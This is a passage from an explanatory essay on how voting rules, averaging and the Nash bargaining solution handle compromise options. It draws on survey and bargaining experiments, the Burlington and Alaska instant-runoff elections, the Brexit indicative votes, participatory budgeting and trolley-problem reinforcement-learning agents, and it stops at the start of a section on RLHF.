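Averaging selects proposal two, and the Nash product selects proposal three. The paper gives two different sets of figures for proposal one, but with either set, proposal one comes last under both rules.

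Bee and cow want the same thing, so they resemble a single group with two-thirds of the weight. If a saving of $1 counts as 0 and a saving of $101 as 100, proposal three is like C at x = 50. Averaging would reject it, because averaging selects C only when x is above about 67. A majority vote among the groups would also reject it, because two of the three rank proposal two first.

Adding the same amount to every group's savings can change which proposal has the highest product. Suppose every group saved a further $100 under every proposal. Both sums would rise by $300, so the gap between them would stay the same, but the products would be about 4.1 million for proposal two and 3.4 million for proposal three. Proposal two would then win under both rules. The experiment does not show whether people's choices would also change, because all the benefits it used were between 1 and 101.

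When every benefit is 1, 51 or 101, the two rules disagree in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios. Moore and colleagues used 18 of these and others where the rules agree. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and accepted only people who passed a chart-reading test. Of the 3,239 who tried, 646 passed.

There were four conditions, with 102 participants in each. One group saw only text. A second also saw a bar chart in which a proposal's area corresponded to the sum, a third saw a three-dimensional chart in which its volume corresponded to the product, and a fourth saw both charts. The middle three columns below cover the 216 answers in each condition to scenarios where the rules disagree. The last column covers scenarios where they agree.

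| Charts | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose neither | Chose the proposal both rules favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |

In every condition, participants chose the proposal favoured by the product at least three times as often as the one favoured by the sum. The text-only results are the least reliable, because when both rules favoured the same proposal, those participants chose it only 42% of the time, and guessing would have given 33%. The charts made the answers more consistent and do not seem to have pushed people towards the product, since its share was highest among those who saw only the area chart, which was meant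 to display the sum. However, that chart also makes it obvious when a group gets almost nothing.

Moore and colleagues doubt that participants were multiplying in their heads. A simpler explanation is that people like a high total but dislike inequality. They test a formula of this kind, which subtracts a fraction of the average gap between pairs of groups from a fraction of the average benefit. With a weight of 0.3 on inequality and 0.7 on benefit, proposal two scores 0.7 × 67.7 − 0.3 × 66.7, or about 27. Proposal three has no gaps, so it scores 0.7 × 51, or about 36.

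At other weights, this formula and the Nash product sometimes favoured different options, and participants then tended to choose the product's option. But at weights of 0.2 and 0.3, the two favoured the same option in every scenario tested. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the plain sum, but it can't show whether the Nash product or a moderate dislike of inequality better explains people's choices. The difference matters for the company with the assistant because a rule that subtracts for inequality, unlike the Nash product, needs a common scale for the two groups.

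Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to several language models of the time. When neither rule was described, GPT-4 chose the proposal favoured by the Nash product in 63 of 72 answers and never chose the one favoured by the sum. But when both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 of 40 answers, although it could work out both rules when asked. So GPT-4 was probably not following the Nash product, even though its choices often matched it.

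The experiment with people also has limits. All the participants lived in the United States. They knew exactly what each proposal would do for each group, whereas nobody knows, for example, how an AI-written speech will affect a referendum. The groups were always equal in size, so participants never had to decide how much more weight to give a group of 60% than one of 40%.

The word "compromise" may have mattered too. It suggests that every group should get something, and in the instructions reproduced in the paper, the language models were also told that several parties might have to accept slightly less. If people had been asked which proposal the department should adopt, they might have cared more about the total. The participants also belonged to none of the groups, so they didn't have to give anything up themselves, as Group 1 would under proposal three.

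### How often the two rules disagree

People's preference for one rule matters in practice only when the rules produce different choices. Moore and colleagues looked for such cases in three existing datasets. Value Kaleidoscope lists values for and against actions in everyday moral dilemmas. NLPositionality contains judgements of social situations by people from different demographic groups, and the Moral Machine is a worldwide survey about whom a self-driving car should save.

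| Dataset | Cases where the rules disagree | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 1,521 of 98,694 | 1.5% |
| NLPositionality | 3 of 291 | 1.0% |
| Moral Machine | 89 of 12,600 | 0.7% |

The paper gives the first share as 15%, but its counts give 1.5%, so the decimal point is probably missing. At 1.5%, Value Kaleidoscope is similar to the other two datasets.

These shares are weak evidence of how often the rules would disagree in real disputes. When Moore and colleagues generated scenarios with random benefits between 1 and 101, the rules disagreed in 17% of them. In their worked examples from Value Kaleidoscope and the Moral Machine, all the scores are between 1 and 2. Ranking options by the product is equivalent to adding the logarithms of the scores, and over such a narrow range the logarithm is almost a straight line, so the product and the sum give nearly the same ranking. Moore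 and colleagues call the figures rough and note that the number of disagreements varies greatly with the form of the numbers. They add that even a small share can mean many decisions when an automated system makes them at scale.

### Totals, minimums and bargaining power

Some earlier experiments seem to support averaging, but they compared the total with the minimum, not with the Nash product. As Moore and colleagues report, Bruner found that participants preferred the largest total to the best result for the worst-off person, and Frohlich and colleagues had a similar result. Suppose one policy gives three people 10 points each and another gives them 9, 100 and 100. The first has the better minimum, but the second has the larger sum and the larger product, so someone who chooses the second may be following either rule.

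The sum, the product and the minimum can be seen as three settings of one formula that vary in how heavily they penalise inequality. The sum ignores inequality, the minimum gives absolute priority to the worst-off, and the product is between them. Moore and colleagues found that their participants also strongly preferred the product's proposal to the minimum's when the two differed. Together with Bruner's result, this suggests that people want to protect the worst-off, but not if others would lose too much. In an earlier experiment comparing the sum and the product, Binmore and colleagues found it harder to steer participants towards the sum's answer.

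Group 2 argued for C at (55, 55) over the redesigned version at (75, 45) because C has the higher minimum. Participants who prefer the product to the minimum would probably reject maximising the minimum as a general principle, and the product favours the redesigned version even if the groups count equally. But nobody in these experiments had to choose between two compromises for groups of unequal size.

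People's judgements also depend on whether they see the situation as a negotiation. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked outsiders for the morally best way to split a fixed amount of money between two parties. In one study the parties were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation, and in another they could trade with someone else. In both, the outsiders' answers overwhelmingly favoured the party in the stronger position, and standard models of bargaining predicted them precisely. When the money was a donation instead, the pattern reversed.

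Participants in the negotiation studies apparently did not regard bargaining power as an unfair advantage to be corrected. This is a problem for the view that a good bargaining rule should protect people from a weak position. When group 1 depended on the assistant and the company threatened to withdraw it, the Nash solution gave A only a 20% chance, which seemed less than a group of 60% deserved. Observers who saw the dispute as an ordinary negotiation might think this result was right, but if they saw the company as providing a public service, their judgements might be closer to those about donations. The same stakeholders could therefore approve of different compromises depending on how the company described its actions, although judgements about splitting money may not carry over to rules about speech.

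### Bargaining for money

Compromise can cost people money when they bargain for themselves, unlike when they judge other people's disputes. In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018), 112 participants at the University of East Anglia bargained in pairs over short lists of contracts. Each contract set how many points each person would get, with 20 points worth £1. A pair had two minutes to exchange messages and propose contracts. A contract was binding if both selected it, and if they failed to agree, neither got anything. Each participant played 22 rounds with changing partners and was paid for three of them.

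In several rounds, one contract gave 40 points to the first person and 120 to the second, another did the reverse, and a third gave both people the same amount. The unequal contracts are like A and B, and the equal one is like C. If 40 points count as 0 and 120 as 100, x is the equal contract's value, measured in money.

| Equal contract | x in money | Agreed on the equal contract | Agreed on an unequal one | Used rock-paper-scissors |
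|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 each | 50 | 95% | 4% | 4% |
| 70 each | 37.5 | 83% | 17% | 13% |
| 60 each | 25 | 79% | 13% | 11% |
| 50 each | 12.5 | 46% | 43% | 29% |
| 40 each | 0 | 4% | 85% | 40% |

When the equal contract gave each person 60 points, nearly four-fifths of the pairs chose it, even though a fair coin toss between the unequal contracts would have given each person an expected 80. In money terms, this compromise is at x = 25, well below the value it would need for averaging or the Nash product to choose it over one of the extremes or a lottery between them.

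With only the three contracts available, maximising the Nash product selects the equal contract when it gives each person 70 points (70 × 70 = 4,900, compared with 40 × 120 = 4,800), but not when it gives each 60 (60 × 60 = 3,600). If a coin toss is also allowed, the rule rejects the equal contract even at 70. The pairs kept choosing the equal contract even when both versions of the rule rejected it.

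This does not prove that the participants made a mistake, or that they wanted a result both considered worse than a gamble. In the running example, x measures how people value an option compared with a gamble, which the amount of money alone does not show. A participant who disliked risk, or disliked getting a third of what their partner got, could prefer a certain 60 to a toss between 40 and 120. A company that estimated x from outside, by counting words removed from a speech or minutes lost by a user, could also misjudge it and reject a compromise that people would gladly accept.

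The pairs did respond to the size of the total. Galeotti and colleagues divide what one person gains from moving to an unequal contract by what the other loses. Averaging with equal weights selects an unequal contract whenever this ratio exceeds one to one. When the equal contract gave each person 60 points, the ratio was 60 to 20, or three to one, and most pairs kept the equal contract. When it gave 50 each, the ratio was seven to one, and pairs were almost evenly divided between equal and unequal contracts. When it stayed at 50 each but the larger share in the unequal contracts rose to 240, the ratio was 19 to one, and 36% of pairs still chose equality. Another 13% reached no agreement and got nothing.

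Few pairs chose equal shares when both people could do better without them. When the choice was between 50 each and a contract giving 60 to one and 70 to the other, with either person able to take the larger share, only 4% of pairs chose 50 each. Participants would accept a smaller total to avoid a large sacrifice by one side, but they would rarely both give up money just to end up equal.

### Tossing for it, and leaving an option out

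When the equal contract was poor, many pairs invented a lottery. They agreed to type "rock", "paper" or "scissors" at the same moment, and the winner got the contract they preferred. Galeotti and colleagues found that pairs did this in 25% of the rounds with two opposed unequal contracts, and that these games produced almost half of the unequal agreements in those rounds. The result was not binding, but the losers almost always accepted it.

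This is some evidence against Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's suspicion that people dislike tossing a coin for everything, at least when the sums are small and the alternative is a bad compromise. It also resembles the coin toss that both groups prefer to C when x is below 50, although the pairs mostly chose to toss only when the equal contract was much worse than that.

Pairs rarely used rock-paper-scissors when one of the unequal contracts was missing. When they could choose only between the equal contract and one that favoured the second person, a lottery would have let them share the advantage, but just 2% of these rounds involved the game. When the equal contract paid 60 points each, for example, 30% of the conversations included a standoff between the two contracts, and no pair settled it with the game. People seem willing to let chance decide between two opposite extremes, but not between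 an extreme and a compromise.

But the Nash solution can be a lottery between an extreme and a compromise, as it was with A and C at x = 55. The pairs had no easy way to produce unequal odds, which a formal procedure could provide. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect stakeholders to find such a lottery natural.

Removing an unequal contract also changed how often pairs chose the equal one. When the equal contract gave each person 50 points, 46% of pairs agreed on it with two opposed alternatives and 32% with one. At 60 points, the figures were 79% and 64%. At 70 points, pairs agreed on it less often with two alternatives (83%) than with one (91%). Across all the rounds, they agreed on it more often with two alternatives, about 40% of the time against about 35%. Galeotti and colleagues attribute this modest difference to the equal contract's position between two rival ones.

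These results conflict with Nash's fourth condition, about removing losing options, so they count against his rule as a description of what people do. In an earlier experiment from 1975, described by Galeotti and colleagues, Nydegger and Owen found no such effect when they had pairs divide a dollar. When the rules prevented one person from getting more than 60 cents, the pairs still split the money equally, contrary to what Luce and Raiffa's objection implies. But an equal split of a dollar wastes nothing, so the pairs had little reason to choose a different one.

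The company's list of options may therefore affect how people see each option, as well as how the votes add up. If the company dropped B because refusing such requests was impractical, some of the people who had accepted C as the middle way might start to see it as a watered-down version of the full speech.

Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental Nash program*, compared several ways of running bargaining experiments and found that equal division was more common when participants could chat freely. The pairs in Galeotti and colleagues' experiment could also chat, so their high rates of equal agreement may not carry over to people who only submit ballots. The two people in each pair also had equal power, because either could leave both with nothing. Group 1 faces no such pressure if the company takes a majority vote.

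### Voting for money

In laboratory elections, some voters can win without the consent of the rest. Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, ran series of three-candidate elections and paid participants according to who won. The payments were public, so everyone knew what the others wanted. A majority of less than two-thirds preferred two similar candidates to the third but disagreed about which of the two was better. The minority favoured the third candidate, who had the most first choices.

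In a hypothetical election, the two similar candidates might be the favourites of 30% and 28% of voters, and the third candidate the favourite of 42%. If everyone votes for their favourite, the third candidate wins under plurality voting, although 58% would prefer either of the others. A candidate who would lose every one-to-one vote is called a Condorcet loser. The majority can prevent this result only if enough supporters of one similar candidate vote for the other.

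Forsythe and colleagues tested whether opinion polls helped majority voters settle on one of their two candidates. Polls before the election significantly reduced how often the Condorcet loser won. The winner was usually whichever majority candidate came first on the poll and the ballot, so voters were apparently using an arbitrary cue to coordinate. When the same voters held a series of identical elections with polls, the two candidates often took turns at winning. This unplanned alternation gave each part of the majority its favourite some of the time.

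In theory, approval voting and the Borda count should make this coordination less necessary, because voters can support a second choice without abandoning their first. In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1996) compared both methods with plurality voting, using a contest based on one of Borda's examples. Condorcet losers occasionally won under all three methods, with or without polls. Plurality elections tended to become two-candidate races, while approval voting and the Borda count often produced close contests among all three candidates.

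Voters acted strategically in the polls as well as on the ballots. By the end of a series, most votes fitted a single equilibrium, a pattern in which no voter could do better by changing their ballot. The equilibrium varied with the group and the voting method. So groups with the same preferences can settle into different voting patterns, and a method that gives credit for second choices does not guarantee that voters will use it to elect a broadly acceptable option.

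None of these elections included a compromise between two opposed camps, so they test the problem only indirectly. They are closest to the three-way contest over the assistant, which A won under plurality voting with 40 first choices to B's 35 and C's 25. B's supporters might see from a poll that they could not win, and some might switch to C. If 16 did, C would have 41 votes and beat A. But A's supporters could use the same poll to warn that C was gaining. With only two groups, split 60/40, group 1 would learn from the poll that it could win without giving up anything.

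## What recorded elections, parliaments and public budgets show

In a laboratory election, the experimenters know what each outcome is worth to each voter because they set the payments. Real ballots seldom show this, since most record only a ranking or a set of approvals. Voting records are therefore a fair test of how voting misses a compromise, since that depends on rankings, but a poor test of how averaging does, since that depends on how strongly voters prefer one option to another.

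### Burlington and Alaska

In two American elections, the published ballots show an instant runoff eliminating a Condorcet winner because too few voters ranked that candidate first.

Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant runoff in March 2009. The main candidates were Bob Kiss, the sitting mayor, from the left-wing Progressive Party; Kurt Wright, a Republican; Andy Montroll, a Democrat; and Dan Smith, an independent.

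| Candidate | First choices | Second stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 2,951 | 3,294 | 4,061 |
| Kiss | 2,585 | 2,981 | 4,313 |
| Montroll | 2,063 | 2,554 | out |
| Smith | 1,306 | out | |

Smith went out first, along with a few write-ins and a Green candidate who had 35 votes. Montroll went out next, and Kiss beat Wright by 252 votes. But *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose* (Bristow-Johnson, 2023) used the city's ballot files to show that voters preferred Montroll to Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476 and to Wright by 4,597 to 3,664.

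At the second stage, 1,510 of Wright's supporters had Montroll as their next choice, and 495 had Kiss. Those preferences never counted, because Wright stayed in until the end. If 371 of the 1,510 had put Montroll first, despite preferring Wright, Wright would have been eliminated instead of Montroll, and Montroll would have won. By voting honestly, they helped elect Kiss, the candidate they liked least. Burlington's voters repealed the system a year later by 52% to 48%, though the city used it again for its mayoral election in 2024.

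Alaska held a special election for its seat in the US House of Representatives in August 2022. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, faced two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, give these counts:

| Candidate | First choices | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 91,266 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 86,026 |
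| Begich | 53,810 | out |

Begich was eliminated first. Of his ballots, 27,053 went to Palin, 15,467 went to Peltola, and 11,290 ranked nobody else. In head-to-head votes, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618.

Under instant-runoff voting, a candidate can lose by gaining first-choice votes. This flaw led MacAskill and colleagues to reject the method, and the same ballots provide an example from a real election. Graham-Squire and McCune calculate that if 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had put Peltola first and Palin second, Peltola would have lost. Palin would have been eliminated before Begich, who would then have beaten Peltola in the final round.

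Begich was the Condorcet winner, but whether he was a good compromise depends on how much voters liked their second choices. About 63% of Peltola's voters and 58% of Palin's ranked him second, but the rankings don't show whether they thought him nearly as good as their favourite or only slightly better than the remaining candidate. Suppose each voter's favourite is worth 100 points, a second choice is worth x, and anyone ranked last or left off the ballot is worth 0. Begich's total is then 5,381,000 + 81,456x and Peltola's is 7,579,900 + 19,119x. Begich has the highest total if x is above about 35, and otherwise Peltola does. The same calculation for Burlington's last three candidates favours Montroll if x is above about 31, and otherwise Wright.

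If x was the same for everyone, averaging would therefore have chosen the middle candidate in both elections, even if voters were lukewarm about their second choices. We cannot confirm from the ballots that x was above the threshold. Clelland (2023) had the same difficulty in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* when estimating who would have won under other voting methods. Under approval voting, Peltola would probably still have won, though this is far from certain. Under STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates and the two highest scorers go to a runoff, Begich would almost certainly have won.

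People also disagree about whether the wrong candidate won. Bristow-Johnson calls the Burlington result a failure of majority rule because more voters preferred Montroll to Kiss than the reverse. On that view, a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. But Graham-Squire and McCune note that Peltola's supporters would have protested if Begich had won with the fewest first choices.

### How often this happens

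Both elections are famous because they are unusual. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections, roughly half of them political. The institute believes this is the largest study of its kind, and it found that instant-runoff voting and methods designed to elect Condorcet winners chose the same candidate in the overwhelming majority of them. Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* breaks the political elections down into 567 American, 327 Australian and 1,128 Scottish contests. The Scottish figures need careful interpretation because each of those elections fills several council seats.

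McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, describe two more misses from 2021, in a city council election in Moab, Utah, and a mayoral race in Hunters Hill, Australia. The Moab election brings the known American cases to three out of 567 elections, or about 0.5%. An earlier audit, *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023), excluded elections won outright on first choices. Its rate was 1.1%, according to Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*.

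So instant runoffs rarely eliminate a Condorcet winner, but this doesn't show that they rarely reject a good compromise. In 228 of the 421 American elections that Fox and Bruyns studied, one candidate had more than half the first choices and was therefore automatically the Condorcet winner, as A is in the 60/40 contest over the assistant. If an election is judged by whether the Condorcet winner wins, A's victory counts as a success even if both groups valued the compromise, C, at 99.

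In one contest in their data, the 2022 election for Alaska's House District 6, the Republican Sarah Vance had 52% of first choices, but two of the five versions of the Borda count would have elected the independent Louis Flora. Flora's win under those two versions is due more to how they score incomplete ballots than to any wish for a compromise. Only 735 of Vance's 4,960 voters ranked Flora second, while 3,907 ranked nobody else. A version that gives no points to unranked candidates elects Vance.

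The rate may also be higher where opinion is more divided. McCune and Wilson simulated three-candidate elections in which voters and candidates had positions on one or two dimensions. Because they assigned the positions, they could measure each candidate's total distance from the voters, which can't be measured from real ballots. Instant-runoff voting elected the candidate with the greatest total distance in a share of elections that was usually below 5%, but exceeded 20% under some models. The high rates came from extremely polarised electorates, typically after the count had eliminated a centrist. A company choosing between two opposed groups is closer to these polarised simulations than to an ordinary council election.

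A consultation about an assistant would probably also involve fewer people and more options than an election. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked elections and in all 328 Australian ones. One exception was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, where Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. But only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free internet voting service had a Condorcet winner. Those with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Some of the other polls may have had ties, which are more likely with so few voters, rather than cycles like Oakland's. Still, a small panel with a long list of possible behaviours could easily find that no option beats all the rest.

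### Eight votes on Brexit

In March 2019, after refusing to approve the agreement that Theresa May's government had negotiated for leaving the European Union, the House of Commons held "indicative votes" to find out what members would support. These votes did not bind the government. The Speaker selected eight motions. HuffPost UK's *Indicative Votes* explains that members answered yes or no to each one and could support as many as they liked.

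The 27 March figures are from UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?*. Hansard, the official record, records the results of the second round on 1 April, and Parallel Parliament's *EU: Withdrawal and Future Relationship (Votes)* (2019) reproduces them. Each cell gives the ayes, then the noes.

| Option | 27 March | 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Leave without a deal | 160–400 | – |
| Common Market 2.0 (single market and a customs union) | 188–283 | 261–282 |
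| Membership of EFTA and the EEA (single market only) | 65–377 | – |
| Permanent customs union | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Labour's alternative plan | 237–307 | – |
| Revoke Brexit to avoid leaving without a deal | 184–293 | 191–292 (reworded) |
| Confirmatory public vote on any deal | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| Preferential trade terms if no deal was reached | 139–422 | – |

Every motion failed on both days. The closest was the customs union, under which Britain and the EU would have charged no tariffs on each other's goods and the same tariffs on everyone else's. It lost by eight votes on 27 March and by three on 1 April, when it would have passed if two members had switched from no to yes. The division list for the first vote, in TheyWorkForYou's *EU Withdrawal and Future Relationship Votes* (2019), shows 265 to 271, slightly different from the announced result, with 113 members absent.

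Separate yes-or-no votes can reject every compromise, even one that would beat every other option head-to-head. Suppose an assembly is split like the three-way contest over the assistant, with 40 members for A, 35 for B and 25 for C, and C would beat either A or B in a one-to-one vote. The supporters of A and B both value C at 70. In a yes-or-no vote, members compare C with whatever they expect to happen if it fails. If A's supporters think A would then have a 75% chance of prevailing, rejecting C is worth 75 to them, more than the 70 they would get from C, so they vote no. If B's supporters are equally confident about B, they also vote no, and C loses by 75 to 25. A and B fail too, because neither has 50 supporters. The two large groups cannot both be right about their chances, but the procedure does not make them confront this.

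This fits the Brexit votes in one respect. Members who wanted to stay in the EU could reject a customs union in the hope of another referendum, and others could reject it in the hope of a cleaner break. The New World's *Indicative Votes 2* reports that 230 Labour members, 37 Conservatives, five independents and one Liberal Democrat supported the customs union on 1 April. Those were all 273 ayes, so the Scottish National Party, which opposed Brexit, cast no votes for a motion that needed only a few more.

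Some members may have voted strategically, rejecting an option they could have accepted to improve the chances of one they preferred. The New World's *What did we learn from the indicative votes?* reports that Oliver Letwin, who devised the process, had expected no majority in the first round. Members could therefore reject a second choice with little risk and return to it a few days later. Common Market 2.0 gained 73 ayes between the two rounds while the noes fell by only one, so most of the new support must have come from members who had not voted on it the first time. They may have been waiting for a better option, but they may also have been persuaded or followed a change in their party's position.

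Another explanation is that no option was acceptable to both sides. In *Indicative votes 27th March 2019* (2019), the Conservative member Mark Garnier wrote that he rejected the customs union because it would have prevented Britain from striking its own trade deals, and that he rejected Labour's plan for the same reason. If enough members felt as he did, the low vote for these options accurately reflected members' views, and a better procedure would not have rescued them. But Garnier did support one compromise, membership of EFTA and the EEA, which only 64 other members backed. Members who all want some compromise can still defeat every one proposed if they disagree about which to choose.

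Valerie Vaz, a Labour MP, wrote in 2019 that she had voted for Common Market 2.0 subject to a confirmatory referendum. She could not record that condition in her vote because the two proposals were separate motions. MPs who wanted a customs union only with a referendum, or a referendum only on a customs union, might have voted against both motions even though they supported the two together.

The division lists do not show how much each explanation contributed, because a strategic no looks the same as a sincere one. They also do not identify a clear favourite. The customs union had the narrowest defeat on both days, but the confirmatory referendum had the most ayes. Approval voting, which counts only support, would have chosen the referendum, while a rule that subtracted noes from ayes would have chosen the customs union. MPs did not vote directly between the two options on either day.

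### Dividing a city's budget

Participatory budgeting lets residents decide how to spend part of a city's money. They propose projects, the city estimates the costs, and residents vote. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) traces the practice to Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989 and counts more than 11,000 cases since. Because the result is a set of projects, a compromise can be a mix of projects rather than a single one that everyone likes.

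The usual counting method, which researchers call the greedy rule, funds the projects with the most total support until the money runs out. The Method of Equal Shares instead gives each voter an equal share of the budget. It funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares, starting with the one that costs them the least per unit of support.

Suppose 100 residents have 100,000 francs to spend and every project costs 20,000. Sixty residents support five projects, and the other 40 support five different ones. The greedy rule funds all five of the majority's projects, which have 60 votes each, and none of the minority's. Under Equal Shares, each resident controls 1,000 francs, so the majority can pay for three projects and the minority for two.

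That bundle is the compromise. Each group would rather have all five of its own projects, but much prefers the bundle to the other group's five. If all the projects are equally valuable, the bundle is worth 60 to group 1 and 40 to group 2, the same on average as a lottery that matches the population shares, but neither group risks getting nothing. If the first few projects matter most to each group, so that value grows with the square root of the number funded, the bundle is worth about 77 and 63. Its weighted average is then about 72, compared with 60 for the greedy result, so averaging would choose the bundle too. The greedy rule misses it because it counts support for each project separately, as if a fifth project were worth as much to group 1 as its first.

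The city of Aarau, Switzerland, used Equal Shares in 2023 to divide 50,000 francs among 33 proposed projects. About 1,800 of its 22,000 or so residents voted, which gave each voter control of about 28 francs. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) compares the result with what the greedy rule would have done with the same votes:

| | Equal Shares | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 17 | 7 |
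| Every district receives money | yes | no |

The figures show that Equal Shares spread the money more widely. It did not necessarily give residents more than twice as much, because the seven projects would have been more expensive on average. Aarau's ballot used a ten-point system, so it recorded more about the strength of residents' preferences than a simple approval ballot would. But these points do not put different residents' preferences on a common scale.

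Equal Shares can leave money unspent when no group of supporters can afford another project. If the projects in the example cost 16,000 francs each, group 1 could buy three and group 2 two, leaving 20,000. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes how the Polish town of Wieliczka dealt with this in its 2023 Green Million vote. The town raised every voter's share slightly and ran the method again, repeating this until the chosen projects used up the budget or went over it. If they went over, the previous result stood. In the example, group 1 could afford a fourth project once each share reached about 1,067 francs. The final split would be four to two, which is less proportional than three to two but leaves less money unspent.

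Sharing the money also disadvantages voters who wanted the most popular projects. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* applied Equal Shares to records of earlier votes and found that it could leave the four projects with the most support unfunded. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) compared the two rules on 35 budget votes from 2019 to 2022. Equal Shares distributed satisfaction more evenly among voters but lowered the average. It also seemed to match more closely the mix of project types that voters wanted, though that difference was not statistically significant.

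The Amsterdam researchers also found Equal Shares harder to explain than the greedy rule, and wrote an explanation for the general public alongside their analysis. Aarau put such an explanation on its website before the vote, and afterwards published how the money was divided between districts.

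## What happens in trained machines

Ballots and budgets seldom show how much each side would have liked the option that lost. In a simulated world, the designers set those values, so they can see when a machine passes over a compromise. In an early experiment of this kind, described in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents that were unsure which of two moral theories to follow. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that score well.

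### Trolleys on a grid

The agent moves around a small grid while a runaway trolley heads towards X people. The agent can do nothing, stand on a switch that diverts the trolley towards two other people, or push a large man onto the track, which harms him but stops the trolley. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only the harm the agent causes and treats pushing as much worse than switching.

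| | Push the man | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

At X = 5, each theory's scores span four points, and the switch is three points above the worst option on both. It is therefore at x = 75 on the scale used for the assistant, which makes it a fairly good compromise. With weight w on the utilitarian theory, pushing scores 3w − 4, the switch scores −1 − w, and doing nothing scores −5w, so a plain weighted sum selects the switch for any w between 0.25 and 0.75. If the switch instead scored −3.2 on the utilitarian theory and −2.2 on the deontological one, it would be at x = 45, below the straight line joining the extremes, and no weights would select it.

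Ecoffet and Lehman doubted that the two theories' numbers could be put on a common scale, so they looked for rules that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its units. In the first, Nash voting, a separate player represents each theory and learns to use its votes to that theory's advantage. Every player gets the same budget of votes for each run of the simulation, and at each step it can cast votes for or against any action. The program multiplies each player's votes by its theory's credence and carries out the action with the highest total. Nash voting is named after the Nash equilibrium of this game and is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution.

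Apart from minor artefacts, agents trained this way never chose the switch. They pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had more credence. Suppose the utilitarian theory has a credence of 0.6 and uses its whole voting budget to support pushing. The deontological theory has a budget of 0.4. If it uses all of that to support the switch, pushing wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If it uses all of it to oppose pushing, pushing still has 0.2 and the switch has nothing. Any split between the two also leaves pushing 0.2 ahead. For a single decision, Nash voting is therefore a form of majority voting, and the quality of the compromise makes no difference.

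Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that the players were exploiting their knowledge of each other. They repeated the training, randomly assigning each player one of the two theories or an artificial "altered deontology", which rates pushing at −1 and the switch at −4. A player could no longer predict which action its opponent would oppose most. When the utilitarian and deontological players met in the test, the agent sometimes chose the switch. This remedy resembles Newberry and Ord's parliament, whose delegates compromise because they misunderstand how their votes count. The remedy would be hard to use with real groups, who usually know what their opponents want.

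### Variance voting and the doomsday option

The second rule, variance voting, prevents tactical voting because the program calculates each theory's votes directly from its values, after rescaling them so that every theory has the same average spread across the decisions the agent may face. It then weights the votes by credence and adds them up. Agents trained this way chose the switch whenever the two credences were fairly similar, and chose it more often as the number of people at risk rose.

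Variance voting is a version of averaging with a particular choice of scale. It can therefore miss compromise options too, and no credences would lead it to pick the switch at (−3.2, −2.2). It also shares the problem that Abdullah, the grant-maker, had when someone proposed injecting rats with random chemicals. In a simpler trolley problem, the agent could divert the trolley towards one person, do nothing, or trigger a "doomsday" that harmed a great many people.

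| | Divert towards one | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontological theory | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Doomsday is not the best option under either theory. But when it was on the list, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. Suppose X were always 5. With only the first two options, rescaling gives both theories equally strong votes, so the one with more credence wins. Adding doomsday stretches the utilitarian theory's scale so much that the four-point difference between diverting the trolley and doing nothing has little effect on the result. The agent then diverts the trolley only if its credence in the utilitarian theory is above about 0.89.

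A designer could delete doomsday by hand because every theory rates it worst, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend this to more complicated cases. In these experiments, the rule that found the compromise was sensitive to the addition of doomsday. Nash voting was unaffected by it but missed the compromise.

### Learning from pooled comparisons

The values of the theories on the grid were given, but developers of a language model have to infer what people value, usually by pooling annotators' choices between pairs of answers. They fit a scoring function, called a reward model, to these choices, so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback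 (RLHF).

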